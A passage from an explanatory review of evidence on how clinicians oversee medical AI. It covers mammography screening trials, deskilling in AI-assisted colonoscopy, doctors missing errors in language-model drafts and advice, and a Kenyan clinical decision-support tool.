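Lång and colleagues deliberately showed radiologists the score early "to take advantage of the bias introduced by AI", the same tendency that the laboratory studies present as a danger. A radiologist who knows that cancer is very unlikely should raise fewer false alarms, and one who knows that it is fairly likely should look harder.

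The results in the table come from two reports on the full trial: *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) and *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026).

| | With AI | Double reading |
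|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Screen readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists using AI did 44.2% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost the same number of false positives. This is an excellent result for a screening programme that cannot hire enough radiologists.

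The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, because these are the cancers that screening missed. The researchers had decided in advance that AI-supported reading would pass if this rate was at most 20% higher than without AI. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so it passed. Allegretto, in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*, reported that AI reduced interval cancers by 12%. The trial does not establish a reduction, because the confidence interval also includes an increase of up to 18%. An expert panel writing in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* calls the reduction non-significant and still supports reading with AI, which seems a fair summary of the evidence.

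The gain in sensitivity also needs careful interpretation, because radiologists using AI found 76 more cancers at screening, but only about 11 fewer interval cancers appeared afterwards (about 82 with AI and 93 without, based on the rates in the table). Women were assigned to the two groups at random, so the groups should have had similar numbers of cancers to begin with. Apart from chance, the likely explanation is that many of the extra cancers had counterparts in the other group that were still undetected two years later. Some of those would have surfaced at the next screening or after it. Others might never have caused any harm, and finding such a cancer means treating a woman unnecessarily.

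The types of cancer are fairly reassuring on this point. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive and 23 were in situ, meaning they had not spread into the surrounding tissue. The AI group did not have more low-grade in situ cancers, the kind most likely to be harmless, than the other group.

Sensitivity also depends on how long researchers keep counting cancers after screening. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* evaluated Google's system on 115,973 mammograms from England's health service, with 39 months of follow-up. Over that period, the first reader's sensitivity was 43.7% and the AI's was 54.1%, but the length of follow-up means neither figure is comparable with MASAI's. The same researchers then ran the system at 12 sites without using its results in patient care, and found that they had to recalibrate its threshold for the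 current images. MASAI used a single AI system and a single make of mammography machine, so a hospital with different equipment can't assume that the same scores would mean the same thing.

The readers in MASAI were not typical of radiologists everywhere. Sixteen radiologists at one unit in Malmö read for the whole trial, and most had more than five years' experience. Only those with more than two years' experience could read alone. Given what Dratsch and colleagues found about inexperienced radiologists, that rule may have affected the result, and a programme with newer staff might do worse.

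### How often the Swedish readers disagreed with the software

Hernström and colleagues report that the radiologists in MASAI recalled only 38.9% of the women with the highest-risk flag, despite the instruction to recall them unless the finding was obviously false. Among the first 80,000 women, 490 had the flag. The radiologists recalled 189 of them, and 136 of those had cancer. Recalling all 490 would have added 301 women to the 861 recalled in the AI group, an increase of about a third.

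They also found cancers that the software had ranked low. They found six in the 30,464 examinations with scores of 1 to 7, or about one in 5,000, and 30 in the 6,351 with scores of 8 or 9.

These counts cover only the successes. They do not show how many of the 301 women whom the radiologists cleared had a cancer that the software had correctly flagged, or how many cancers a radiologist passed over because the score was low. A radiologist who reads 5,000 examinations for each cancer is working in the conditions where automation complacency is most likely. The gain in cancer detection grew from 20% in the first 80,000 women to 29% in the whole trial, and Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists may have been learning to use the software and coming to trust it more. If so, that trust helped during the trial, but the earlier report warned that it could turn into over-reliance with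 time.

### PRAIM and its safety net

Germany's PRAIM study is larger than MASAI and recorded more about how radiologists responded to the AI, but it was not randomised. It covered 461,818 women at 12 screening sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Two radiologists read every examination, and each could choose case by case whether to use a viewer with AI support.

In that viewer, the AI tagged as normal the 59.4% of examinations in the AI group that looked safest. It also had a "safety net" for the 1.5% that looked most suspicious. The radiologist read these without any marks, and the software raised an alert only if she judged the examination clear. She then had to look again and accept or reject the alert. This resembles the order that Amoei and colleagues recommend, in which clinicians commit to a judgment before they see the AI's answer.

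Because the radiologist had already answered, the alerts give a direct record of what she did when the AI disagreed with her.

| Safety-net alerts in the AI group | Number |
|---|---|
| Shown to a radiologist | 2,233 |
| Rejected | 1,156 |
| Accepted | 1,077 |
| Accepted, and the woman was recalled | 541 |
| Accepted, and the woman had cancer | 204 |

Radiologists rejected slightly more than half of the alerts, so they were clearly using their own judgment. Eisemann and colleagues say that the 204 cancers would have been missed without the alerts, although the second radiologist might have caught some of them. Nobody can say yet whether the radiologists were right to reject the other 1,156 alerts, because the researchers don't know how many of those women had cancer. They plan to find out from two to three years of follow-up.

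After statistical adjustment, the detection rate was 6.7 per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, an increase of 17.6%, and the recall rate was about the same. The result depends heavily on that adjustment because some radiologists used the AI viewer for examinations tagged normal, then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly for a zoom function the AI viewer lacked. That pushed suspicious cases into the comparison group, so the researchers had to change their original analysis and weight the data by how likely each examination was to be read with AI. The result held up under several alternative methods, but it still deserves less confidence than MASAI's. Some of the authors also work for Vara, which makes the software.

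More than half of the additional cancers in the German PRAIM study were in situ (0.6 of the 1.0 per 1,000), compared with less than a third in MASAI. Finding harmless cancers is therefore a more serious concern in PRAIM.

### How the laboratory and the trials can both be right

Radiologists with AI found more cancers in the trials, although radiologists in the laboratory missed some with AI that they could have found without it. These findings can both be true because a trial's result combines the gains and the losses. The figures below are invented, but they are close to MASAI's sensitivity and use the drop from 71% to 39% that Chen's team measured.

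| | Cancers | Found without AI | Found with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked by the AI | 80 | 60 | 72 |
| Missed by the AI | 20 | 14 | 8 |
| All | 100 | 74 | 80 |

The readers find 12 more of the cancers that the AI marks and six fewer of those it misses. A trial would correctly report a rise in sensitivity from 74% to 80%. But the six women whose cancers a radiologist would have found unaided are worse off, and the trial's main results would not reveal them. Chen's test set was nearly half AI errors, so it mostly showed the effect in the second row, whereas in screening the AI is right in the overwhelming majority of cases.

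The workflows also differed. Dratsch's radiologists saw a single definite category, the Swedish radiologists saw a graded score, and the German radiologists saw an alert only after giving their own answer. Dratsch has suggested, in RSNA's *AI bias may impair accuracy*, that showing the probability of each output could reduce automation bias. In MASAI, a second radiologist still read the examinations with the highest scores. Any of these features might have limited the harm, but the trial tested the whole arrangement at once, so it cannot show which did.

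MASAI was not designed to measure how often readers catch the AI's errors. Researchers can't plant false scores among real patients, but they could run the software on the double-reading group's mammograms, which it did not score during the trial, and pick out the cancers with low scores. If radiologists who never saw the scores found more of those cancers than radiologists who did, the difference would measure automation bias. The comparison should be possible because Lång and colleagues planned to store the trial's mammograms for re-analysis with newer software.

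PRAIM allows a rough version of it now, because the software scored every examination in both groups. In the comparison group, radiologists found 25 cancers among 107,164 examinations the AI classified as normal, or 2.3 per 10,000. In the AI group, where at least one radiologist used the viewer that displayed the tag, they found 20 among 154,891, or 1.3 per 10,000. One would expect this difference if the tag made readers less watchful. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on a tagged examination and 30 seconds on one the AI had left unclassified, although normal images are also quicker to read.

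But the numbers are small, the groups were not randomly assigned, and another figure suggests the opposite. Radiologists in the AI group recalled more of the women whose examinations the AI classified as normal (12.3 per 1,000, compared with 10.8 in the other group), whereas radiologists who had stopped looking would have recalled fewer.

Radiologists achieved little by checking the examinations that the AI tagged as normal. In the AI group, these checks led to 1,905 recalls and found 20 cancers, so 1,885 women had further tests that found no cancer. Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened if no radiologist had read these examinations, which is how some chest X-ray software already works. Compared with ordinary double reading, cancer detection would still have been 16.7% higher, instead of 17.6%, and recalls would have been 15% lower.

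## Colonoscopy and the loss of unaided skill

Most of the mammography studies measured how radiologists perform with the software running. Colonoscopy researchers have also measured how doctors perform without AI. Clinicians need that unaided skill to notice what a tool has missed.

In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist passes a flexible tube with a camera through the large bowel, then withdraws it slowly while inspecting the lining on a screen. She is looking for polyps, which are growths on the lining, and above all for adenomas, the polyps that can turn into cancer. She can usually remove an adenoma during the same examination. According to *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy for Colorectal Lesion Detection*, endoscopists miss 20% to 26% of adenomas in routine practice, and a higher share of small and flat ones.

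AI software analyses the video during the examination. Developers train a neural network on large sets of colonoscopy images and recordings in which people have marked the polyps. When the network detects a likely polyp, the software draws a box around it on the screen. The endoscopist decides whether the box contains a real polyp and whether to remove it. The software can analyse only what the camera shows, so if she withdraws the tube too quickly and never exposes part of the lining, both she and the software will miss any polyp there. The box also appears while she is still searching, so unlike the radiologists who used the safety net in the German PRAIM study, she can't commit to her own answer first.

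### What the adenoma detection rate measures

The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. GI & Hepatology News' *Late post-colonoscopy cancers tied to detection rate* describes a study that found this lower risk over ten years of follow-up.

The rate is a convenient measure, but it depends on the patients as well as the doctor:

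$$\text{detection rate} = \text{share of patients with an adenoma} \times \text{share of those in whom the doctor finds one}$$

Suppose 40% of a doctor's patients have an adenoma and she finds at least one in 71% of those with one. Her detection rate is 28.4%. It would fall to 22.4% if she found one in only 56% of them, or if she worked just as well but only 31.5% of her patients had an adenoma.

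### The Polish study

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reported a fall of exactly this size. Deskilling is the loss of unaided ability after regular work with a tool. The study followed 19 endoscopists at four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021. Each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and their average experience was almost 28 years. The centres then used the tool on some days and not on others. The researchers compared unaided colonoscopies from the three months before AI was introduced with those from the three months after.

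| Colonoscopies | Number | With an adenoma found | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tool arrived | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, tool off | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, tool on | 734 | 186 | 25.3% |

The unaided rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), or 21% of its original value. At the earlier rate, the doctors would have found adenomas in about 184 of the 648 later patients instead of 145. Detection of the most dangerous growths did not fall. The average number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy was the same in both periods, and the doctors found six cancers before and eight after, although these numbers are too small to be reassuring.

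The study didn't randomly assign patients to the earlier or later period, so the two groups may have differed. The later patients were slightly younger (a median age of 59 instead of 62), which would lower the rate, but more of them were men, who have more adenomas. Age alone can't explain the result. The doctors found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over and 14.8% of younger ones, so the share of older patients would have had to drop by about 29 percentage points to produce it. After adjustment for age, sex and the reason for the examination, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower in the later period. But the reason was missing in more than a third of cases, and Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks some differences between the patients probably remained.

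Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), suggested that the doctors were overworked. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, and tired doctors might find fewer adenomas. However, the study counted only diagnostic colonoscopies. Poland had suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity for patients on their waiting lists, so the doctors may have been no busier overall. The bigger problem may be that these patients had fewer adenomas than the earlier ones.

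In an interview with GI & Hepatology News, Budzyń and Romańczyk argued that a fall in several centres and among most of the endoscopists pointed to a genuine change in behaviour. Only four of the 19 improved. But a change in the patients could also lower most doctors' detection rates at once, and the fall was uneven. The rate of the five women dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%, while that of the 14 men dropped from 25.2% to 22.4%, which could be chance. The five women therefore accounted for about two-thirds of the missing detections. The centres with the highest initial rates also had the largest falls. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones.

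Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built up over decades. The researchers suspect that the doctors became "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" without the tool. If so, they were searching less carefully rather than forgetting how to search, though that is no better for their patients. The study had no data on how long the doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which might have revealed such a change in effort.

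### Higher detection with the tool on

The case for using the tool is fairly strong. Zhou cites a meta-analysis of 44 randomised trials in which endoscopists found adenomas in 44.7% of patients with AI and 36.7% without it. The gain can disappear in practice, especially where doctors already find many adenomas. At Zhou's own hospital, the rate was 40.1% with a tool and 41.8% without one. *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population* (Hsu, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) found a significant increase only in an exploratory subgroup, and it came from very small adenomas. According to *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, no randomised trial has shown that AI reduces bowel cancer or deaths from it.

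Budzyń and colleagues think deskilling might have exaggerated the benefit of AI in the trials. If using AI for some patients makes doctors worse at treating the others without it, comparing the two groups overstates the benefit. In their own study, once doctors had the tool, AI seemed to raise detection from 22.4% on days without it to 25.3% on days with it. But both rates are below the 28.4% that the same doctors achieved before they had the tool.

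A large American study is less vulnerable to this objection because its comparison did not depend on doctors who switched between aided and unaided work. *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026) reports on a project that equipped randomly selected hospitals and clinics for military veterans with AI. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) puts the number of colonoscopies in the study at more than 334,000. Adenoma detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at the 42 equipped sites and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at 97 sites without the devices.

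This also casts some doubt on the Polish result. *Comparative Performance of Artificial Intelligence‐Based Computer‐Aided Detection Systems for Colorectal Polyps* pooled 48 trials and found that the tool used in Poland raised detection by about a quarter. If the patients and the doctors' skill had not changed, the Polish doctors should have reached about 36% on AI days, but they reached only 25.3%. Either the tool adds much less than the trials suggest, or something lowered detection on days with and without AI. The American result makes the first explanation less likely, although those doctors used a different tool. A change in the patients seems a plausible cause of at least part of the Polish fall.

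### Contrary results from Norway and Japan

Yuichi Mori, a researcher on the Polish study, also worked on a Norwegian trial that found no deskilling. The trial, reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows the share of colonoscopies in which they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

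| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate differed significantly between the first and last phases. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall to about 23%, so the trial doesn't rule out a substantial loss. These doctors also found no more polyps with AI than without it, which suggests that they never came to rely on it. The trial didn't count polyps under 5 millimetres, where AI helps most and doctors might lose the most skill.

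The tests also differed in timing, as the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may disappear once doctors no longer have the tool. It would then be a reversible habit, but hospitals that use AI routinely would still have to deal with it.

Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, analysed 4,712 colonoscopies from one hospital in Japan where doctors alternated between rooms with and without AI for three years. They found no decline in unaided detection, and doctors who had started with high rates improved. Pedersen and colleagues object that doctors may improve over three years anyway, which could hide a loss of unaided skill.

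Oddly, doctors in the Japanese data also found more invasive cancers without AI (31) than with it (16), though the groups were equal in size. Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, noticed this and suggested that the AI's boxes might distract doctors with trivial growths. In *Reply to Henry and East*, Okumura's team answered that these cancers averaged about two centimetres across, so AI was unlikely to affect whether doctors saw them, and that the patients had probably differed in some unmeasured way. This is reasonable, but unmeasured differences between patients also make the finding about skill less certain.

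All three studies are consistent with an effect in Poland smaller than six points, or with no effect. In a reply to letters about their study, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori called it "hypothesis-generating" and asked for trials to establish whether the effect is real.

### Why lost skill weakens oversight

In one of those letters, printed under the study's own title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) distinguish automation bias, which affects a single decision, from "skill reallocation", which happens over months as a doctor practises a task less, because the tool does it, and focuses on something else. They compare this reallocation to the use of calculators and autopilots and don't consider it harmful in itself, but they say it becomes unsafe when hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the tool is absent or wrong.

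Oversight relies on those skills, and a hospital could lose them without noticing. If the software marks 80 of 100 adenomas, a doctor who finds 75% of adenomas unaided accepts all 80 marks and finds 15 of the other 20, for a total of 95. If her unaided ability falls by a fifth, to 60%, she finds only 12 of those 20, and the total drops to 92. The loss is barely visible while she uses the software, but without it she finds 60 adenomas instead of 75. In the formula for combined error, the share of the software's missed adenomas that she corrects has fallen from 75% to 60%. A hospital that records only aided results may not discover this decline until the software fails.

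### Trainees who never learn to work unaided

Trainees who always work with AI may never acquire the skills that experienced doctors risk losing. Natali (2025) calls this reduced opportunity to learn "upskilling inhibition". The Polish study can't provide evidence about it because all its doctors were experienced. According to Calafiore, an editorial on the American study warns that AI could be a crutch that hides a trainee's weaknesses until someone takes it away.

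The inexperienced Norwegian doctors benefited most from AI, but once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, the doctors' unaided detection was about the same after they used AI as before. The two unaided phases were 17 months apart on average, so the lack of clear improvement might mean that AI held back their learning. But all of them had already done at least 100 colonoscopies, and Pedersen and colleagues cite research in which trainees' detection stopped rising after the first 300. Three of the seven also did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the final phase.

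Contrary to the editorial, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that doctors who had trained with AI scored better on later quality measures than those who had trained without it. But they studied only six endoscopists. A tool that points out polyps could plausibly teach a beginner what to look for, so its effect on her skill may depend on whether she searches for polyps herself before the tool marks them.

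Outside medicine, a randomised trial by the AI company Anthropic tested learning more directly. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* (2026) reports that 52 software engineers completed a coding task, half of them with an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, the engineers who had used the assistant scored 50% on average, and the others scored 67%.

### Unaided practice as a remedy

Van de Sande and colleagues want hospitals to schedule periods of work or simulation with the AI off. In another letter in the same correspondence, Levartovsky and Kopylov propose the same for trainees, along with formal competence tests. Neither letter reports a trial of these measures, and Mori told Scientific American that there is "no established solution against deskilling right now".

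The doctors in the Polish study already had regular days without AI, and they performed 47% of their later colonoscopies unaided. If they did lose skill, that much ordinary unaided work did not prevent it. Practice with feedback on what the doctor missed might work better, but this would need testing.

Van de Sande and colleagues also recommend that hospitals record aided and unaided performance separately, which would reveal a loss hidden in the combined figures. But by the usual sample-size formula, a hospital would need about 800 unaided colonoscopies before introducing the tool and 800 after to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall as large as the Polish one. The 19 Polish endoscopists averaged 34 each in the later period, so a hospital could detect a decline among its doctors as a group long before it could detect one in any individual doctor.

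## Doctors checking language-model advice and drafts

A doctor checking a language model's writing may have dozens of statements to verify, and also has to work out what the model left out. A colonoscopy tool, by comparison, draws a box on the screen, and the endoscopist can look inside it for a polyp.

Omissions are especially hard to catch. Suppose a patient writes that she still has a cough after a week of antibiotics, and the model drafts a reply telling her to rest and finish the course. Every sentence may be reasonable, but if she takes a drug that suppresses her immune system, the reply should have told her to come in. The doctor will realise this only if he remembers the drug or opens her record. The mammography readers in Chen's experiment had similar trouble with cancers that the tool had failed to mark, though they had the whole image in front of them.

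*Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026) divides the checking of medical advice from a model into three steps. The doctor has to confirm that the cited sources exist and contain the information attributed to them, that they have been interpreted correctly, and that the conclusion follows from them and suits the patient. The first step is fairly quick. The last may require the doctor to redo most of the reasoning, in which case the model has saved little work. Asking the model for an explanation doesn't solve this problem, because the explanation is also generated text and may not describe how the model produced its answer.

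Fluent writing may also make doctors less suspicious. A language model can state a wrong diagnosis as fluently and confidently as a good consultant, whereas a sepsis score is only a number. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, calls this effect plausible but found no study that had tested it directly.

Doctors miss many errors in text from language models. Ashoo describes a September 2026 experiment in which junior clinicians looked for hallucinations, or fabricated statements, in medical information from GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024. The clinicians caught 15.8% of the hallucinations, and 13% of the clinicians caught none. They did no better when the clinical stakes were higher. The encounters were simulated, and senior doctors might have caught more.

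### Drafted replies to patients

Many American patients write to their doctors through an online portal, and some hospitals use a language model to draft the replies. In a 2025 experiment, Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages with drafted replies, four of which contained planted errors. The PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that the physicians missed two-thirds of the erroneous drafts on average, and that 75% thought the drafts were safe to use. Only one physician caught all four errors. The other 19 each sent at least one erroneous reply, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*.

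According to a summary by epocrates, a medical reference service, 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians failed to deal with each error. Between 35% and 45% of the erroneous drafts, or seven to nine per error, were sent unedited. The other four to eight physicians who missed each error edited the draft but left the mistake in place. A hospital that treated any edit as proof of review would have counted those physicians as having checked the draft.

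More than a fifth of the drafts in the experiment contained an error, which is probably higher than the rate of dangerous drafts in practice. Mass General Brigham's *Pitfalls and opportunities for generative AI in patient messaging systems* describes an earlier study in which 7% of GPT-4's drafts were unsafe if left unedited. If doctors missed two-thirds of those too, nearly 5% of replies would be unsafe. Newer models may well produce fewer unsafe drafts.

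Doctors seem to use these drafts more cautiously at work than in the experiment. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies. In real-world pilots, clinicians used few of the drafts and nearly always had to edit those they used. Many felt the tool reduced their burden, but measured time savings were inconsistent.

Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports, from an analysis of 146,000 portal conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care physicians, that physicians may spend more time correcting drafts than they would have spent writing their own replies. Careful checking therefore uses up the time that the drafts were supposed to save. The doctors who edit least will save a hospital the most time, but they are also the most likely to send an error.

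### Wrong advice in a diagnostic trial

Training might help doctors decide when to ignore a model's diagnosis. Qazi and colleagues studied 44 trained doctors in a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ordinary medical resources and GPT-4o's recommendations. Half the doctors got the model's unmodified recommendations. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

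| | Unmodified advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points |

NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of the doctors in each group chose to consult the model, which exposed many of them to the errors.

The averages understate the harm done by a wrong recommendation, because half of the advice given to the second group was sound. If that group did as well as the other on the three cases with sound advice, the 14-point loss came entirely from the remaining three cases, where the loss would have averaged about 28 points.

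The trial can't show whether the training reduced automation bias, because every doctor in it had taken the course. Ashoo writes that the training made no difference, but untrained doctors might have done even worse. The trial also had no group working without the model, so it shows that bad advice is worse than good advice, but not how much worse it is than no advice. As in the mammography experiments, the error rate was also far higher than a hospital would accept.

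Doctors in practice may not follow a model so readily. The trial report *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared notes that doctors wrote with and without the chatbot's help. A statistical classifier could barely tell the two sets apart, and the researchers found no significant difference in diagnoses, test orders or treatment plans. They consider this compelling evidence that doctors were not simply adopting the model's assessments. But the result would be the same if the doctors had hardly read those assessments, or if the doctors and the model had usually reached the same conclusion.

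### Heart sounds and a failing AI

The doctors in these experiments had to find errors in individual outputs. A clinician who oversees a tool for months also needs to notice if the tool stops working. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, using an AI that labelled recorded heart sounds "normal" or "abnormal". This AI was not a language model, and a one-word label is much easier to check than a page of advice.

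The study had 48 participants, described as physicians, though 18 were final-year medical students. Each participant classified 40 recordings in four blocks of ten. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but set its recommendations by hand so that it was right 90% of the time in the first block, 60% in the second, 50% in the third and never in the last. In the last block they also paired each sound with the picture of a different recording, as an extra clue that something had gone wrong.

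Half of the participants saw the AI's label before they answered. The other half listened and answered first, then saw the label and could change their answers. Psychologists call the second arrangement cognitive forcing, because it makes people think the problem through before they get advice. Amoei and colleagues recommend the same order for hospitals.

The participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the first block, they did worse than the AI alone. The formula for combined error implies that they wrongly overrode between about 10% of its correct labels, if they corrected none of its errors, and about 21%, if they corrected all of them. In the last block, they corrected 58% of the errors, which was much better than accepting every label but worse than the unaided participants did.

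Answering before seeing the label did not help. In the last block, participants who did so were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the label first. With 24 people in each group, the gap could be due to chance, although the pattern across the four blocks differed significantly between the groups.

The participants who judged first could classify the sounds just as well at the end as at the beginning, so they had not forgotten how or become too tired. In the last block the AI was always wrong, so it disagreed with them exactly when they were right. Every time they switched to its answer, they gave up a correct one. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised accuracy of 96% led participants to doubt themselves instead of the AI. Participants' confidence in their own answers fell sooner than their trust in the system.

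Only six of the 48 participants mentioned unprompted that the AI had become less reliable, and 18 reported a decline when the researchers asked directly about changes in the system. Yet the participants' own disagreements with the AI were evidence of the decline. Someone who classifies three-quarters of the sounds correctly would, on average, disagree with it about three times in the first block and seven or eight times in the last.

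A computer could count those disagreements only if clinicians recorded their own answers, which is a separate reason to have them judge first. Judging first did not protect individual decisions in the experiment, but a hospital could use the recorded answers to spot a rise in disagreement across hundreds of cases, then investigate whether the tool or the clinicians had changed. Schlicker and colleagues likewise think hospitals and developers are better placed than busy doctors to detect malfunctions, and they add that judging first might help preserve skill.

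The experiment was artificial in several ways. A real tool would rarely go from 90% accuracy to zero within 40 cases, and a slower or patchier failure would probably be harder to notice. In practice, a doctor could also examine the patient as well as listen to a recording. Almost half of the participants had no professional experience, although experience did not affect the results.

### A model that checks the clinician

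A language model can also check a clinician's decisions for mistakes. Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, Kenya, uses a tool called AI Consult to do this. Most of Penda's clinicians are clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's supervised internship instead of a medical degree.

GPT-4o checks an officer's notes whenever she moves on from an important part of the record, such as the diagnosis or the prescription. A green tick means it found no concern. A yellow bell marks advice she can choose to open. A red alert interrupts her until she acknowledges it, but she still makes the decision. Michigan Public (2026) describes how a clinician named Njeri referred a child with a heart defect to a specialist. She says she would have missed the defect without the tool.

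Penda's staff spent a long time making the tool usable. In the first version, officers had to press a button to get advice, and they used it in only about 60% of visits. They also ignored a lot of correct advice. The quality team moved the check into the background, at first running it when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the officer had often explained the plan to the patient and felt awkward about changing it, so the team made the check run earlier. The team also relaxed the alerts about incomplete histories, which had been interrupting officers too often.

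In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues compared clinicians with and without the tool during its introduction. In a 2026 trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned officers to work with or without it.

| | 2025 study | 2026 trial |
|---|---|---|
| Patient visits | 39,849 | 9,347 |
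| Clinicians | 106 | 103 |
| Diagnosis with the tool | 16% fewer errors | Odds of an appropriate diagnosis 1.74 times as high |
| Treatment with the tool | 13% fewer errors | Odds of an appropriate plan 1.71 times as high |
| Patients who did badly, with the tool | 3.8% not feeling better | 2.2% had treatment failure |
| Patients who did badly, without it | 4.3% not feeling better | 2.0% had treatment failure |

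Reviewers in both studies found better diagnoses and treatment plans in the records of clinicians who had the tool. In the 2025 study, the tool prevented about one diagnostic error in every 18 visits. Clinicians may also have learned from it, because the share of visits that initially triggered a red alert fell from 45% to 35% during the study. Seven of that study's 18 authors worked for OpenAI, which makes the model, but the later trial had no OpenAI authors and found improvements in the same areas.

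Neither study found a significant benefit in patient outcomes. In the trial, treatment failed a little more often with the tool, but after adjustment the odds of failure were 23% lower (95% confidence interval 45% lower to 8% higher). The adjustment matters because the two groups' patients were spread unevenly across clinics. At one clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with the tool and 401 saw one without it, while at another the numbers were 90 and 585. If some clinics have sicker patients than others, the raw percentages partly reflect differences between clinics.

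The trial may have been too small to detect a benefit. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that the tool prevented five treatment failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 prevented to one added. By the usual sample-size formula, a trial would need about 10,800 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 2% to 1.5%, and this one had about 4,700. The number needed is even higher because patients of the same officer tend to have similar results. Most people who visit a primary care clinic recover within two weeks whatever the officer does, so a catch like Njeri's hardly affects the average.

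But the tool may have improved the records more than the care. It reads officers' notes and prompts them to fill the gaps, which should produce better notes, and the reviewers in both studies judged what the officers had written. The trial found no improvement in specific decisions, such as whether feverish patients got the right antibiotics or whether officers diagnosed high blood pressure. Officers with the tool identified slightly fewer patients as at risk of diabetes.

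An evaluation can avoid relying on notes by having someone else examine the patient. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, used this design at two clinics in Nigeria. Health workers drafted a care plan and could revise it after receiving feedback from a language model. Physicians at the clinic saw the same patients and judged both versions without knowing which was which. Laboratory tests provided a further check.

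In the Kenyan trial, an expert panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the model. It judged 918 safe and appropriate, or mostly so, and 42 at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate, and was neutral about the other 40. Officers followed the advice fully in only 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel thought the officers' decision about whether to follow the advice was unjustified in 716 cases.

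These figures imply that officers neglected a lot of good advice. Even if the panel had objected to all 195 cases of full compliance and to every case with poor or neutral advice, at least 439 cases would remain in which officers wrongly failed to follow good advice in full. The opposite happened in the Pakistani trial. An officer who has already examined the patient and chosen a plan may be reluctant to change it, whereas a doctor consulting a model about an unfamiliar written case is looking for an answer. Having clinicians judge first could therefore protect them from bad advice but also keep patients from benefiting from good advice.

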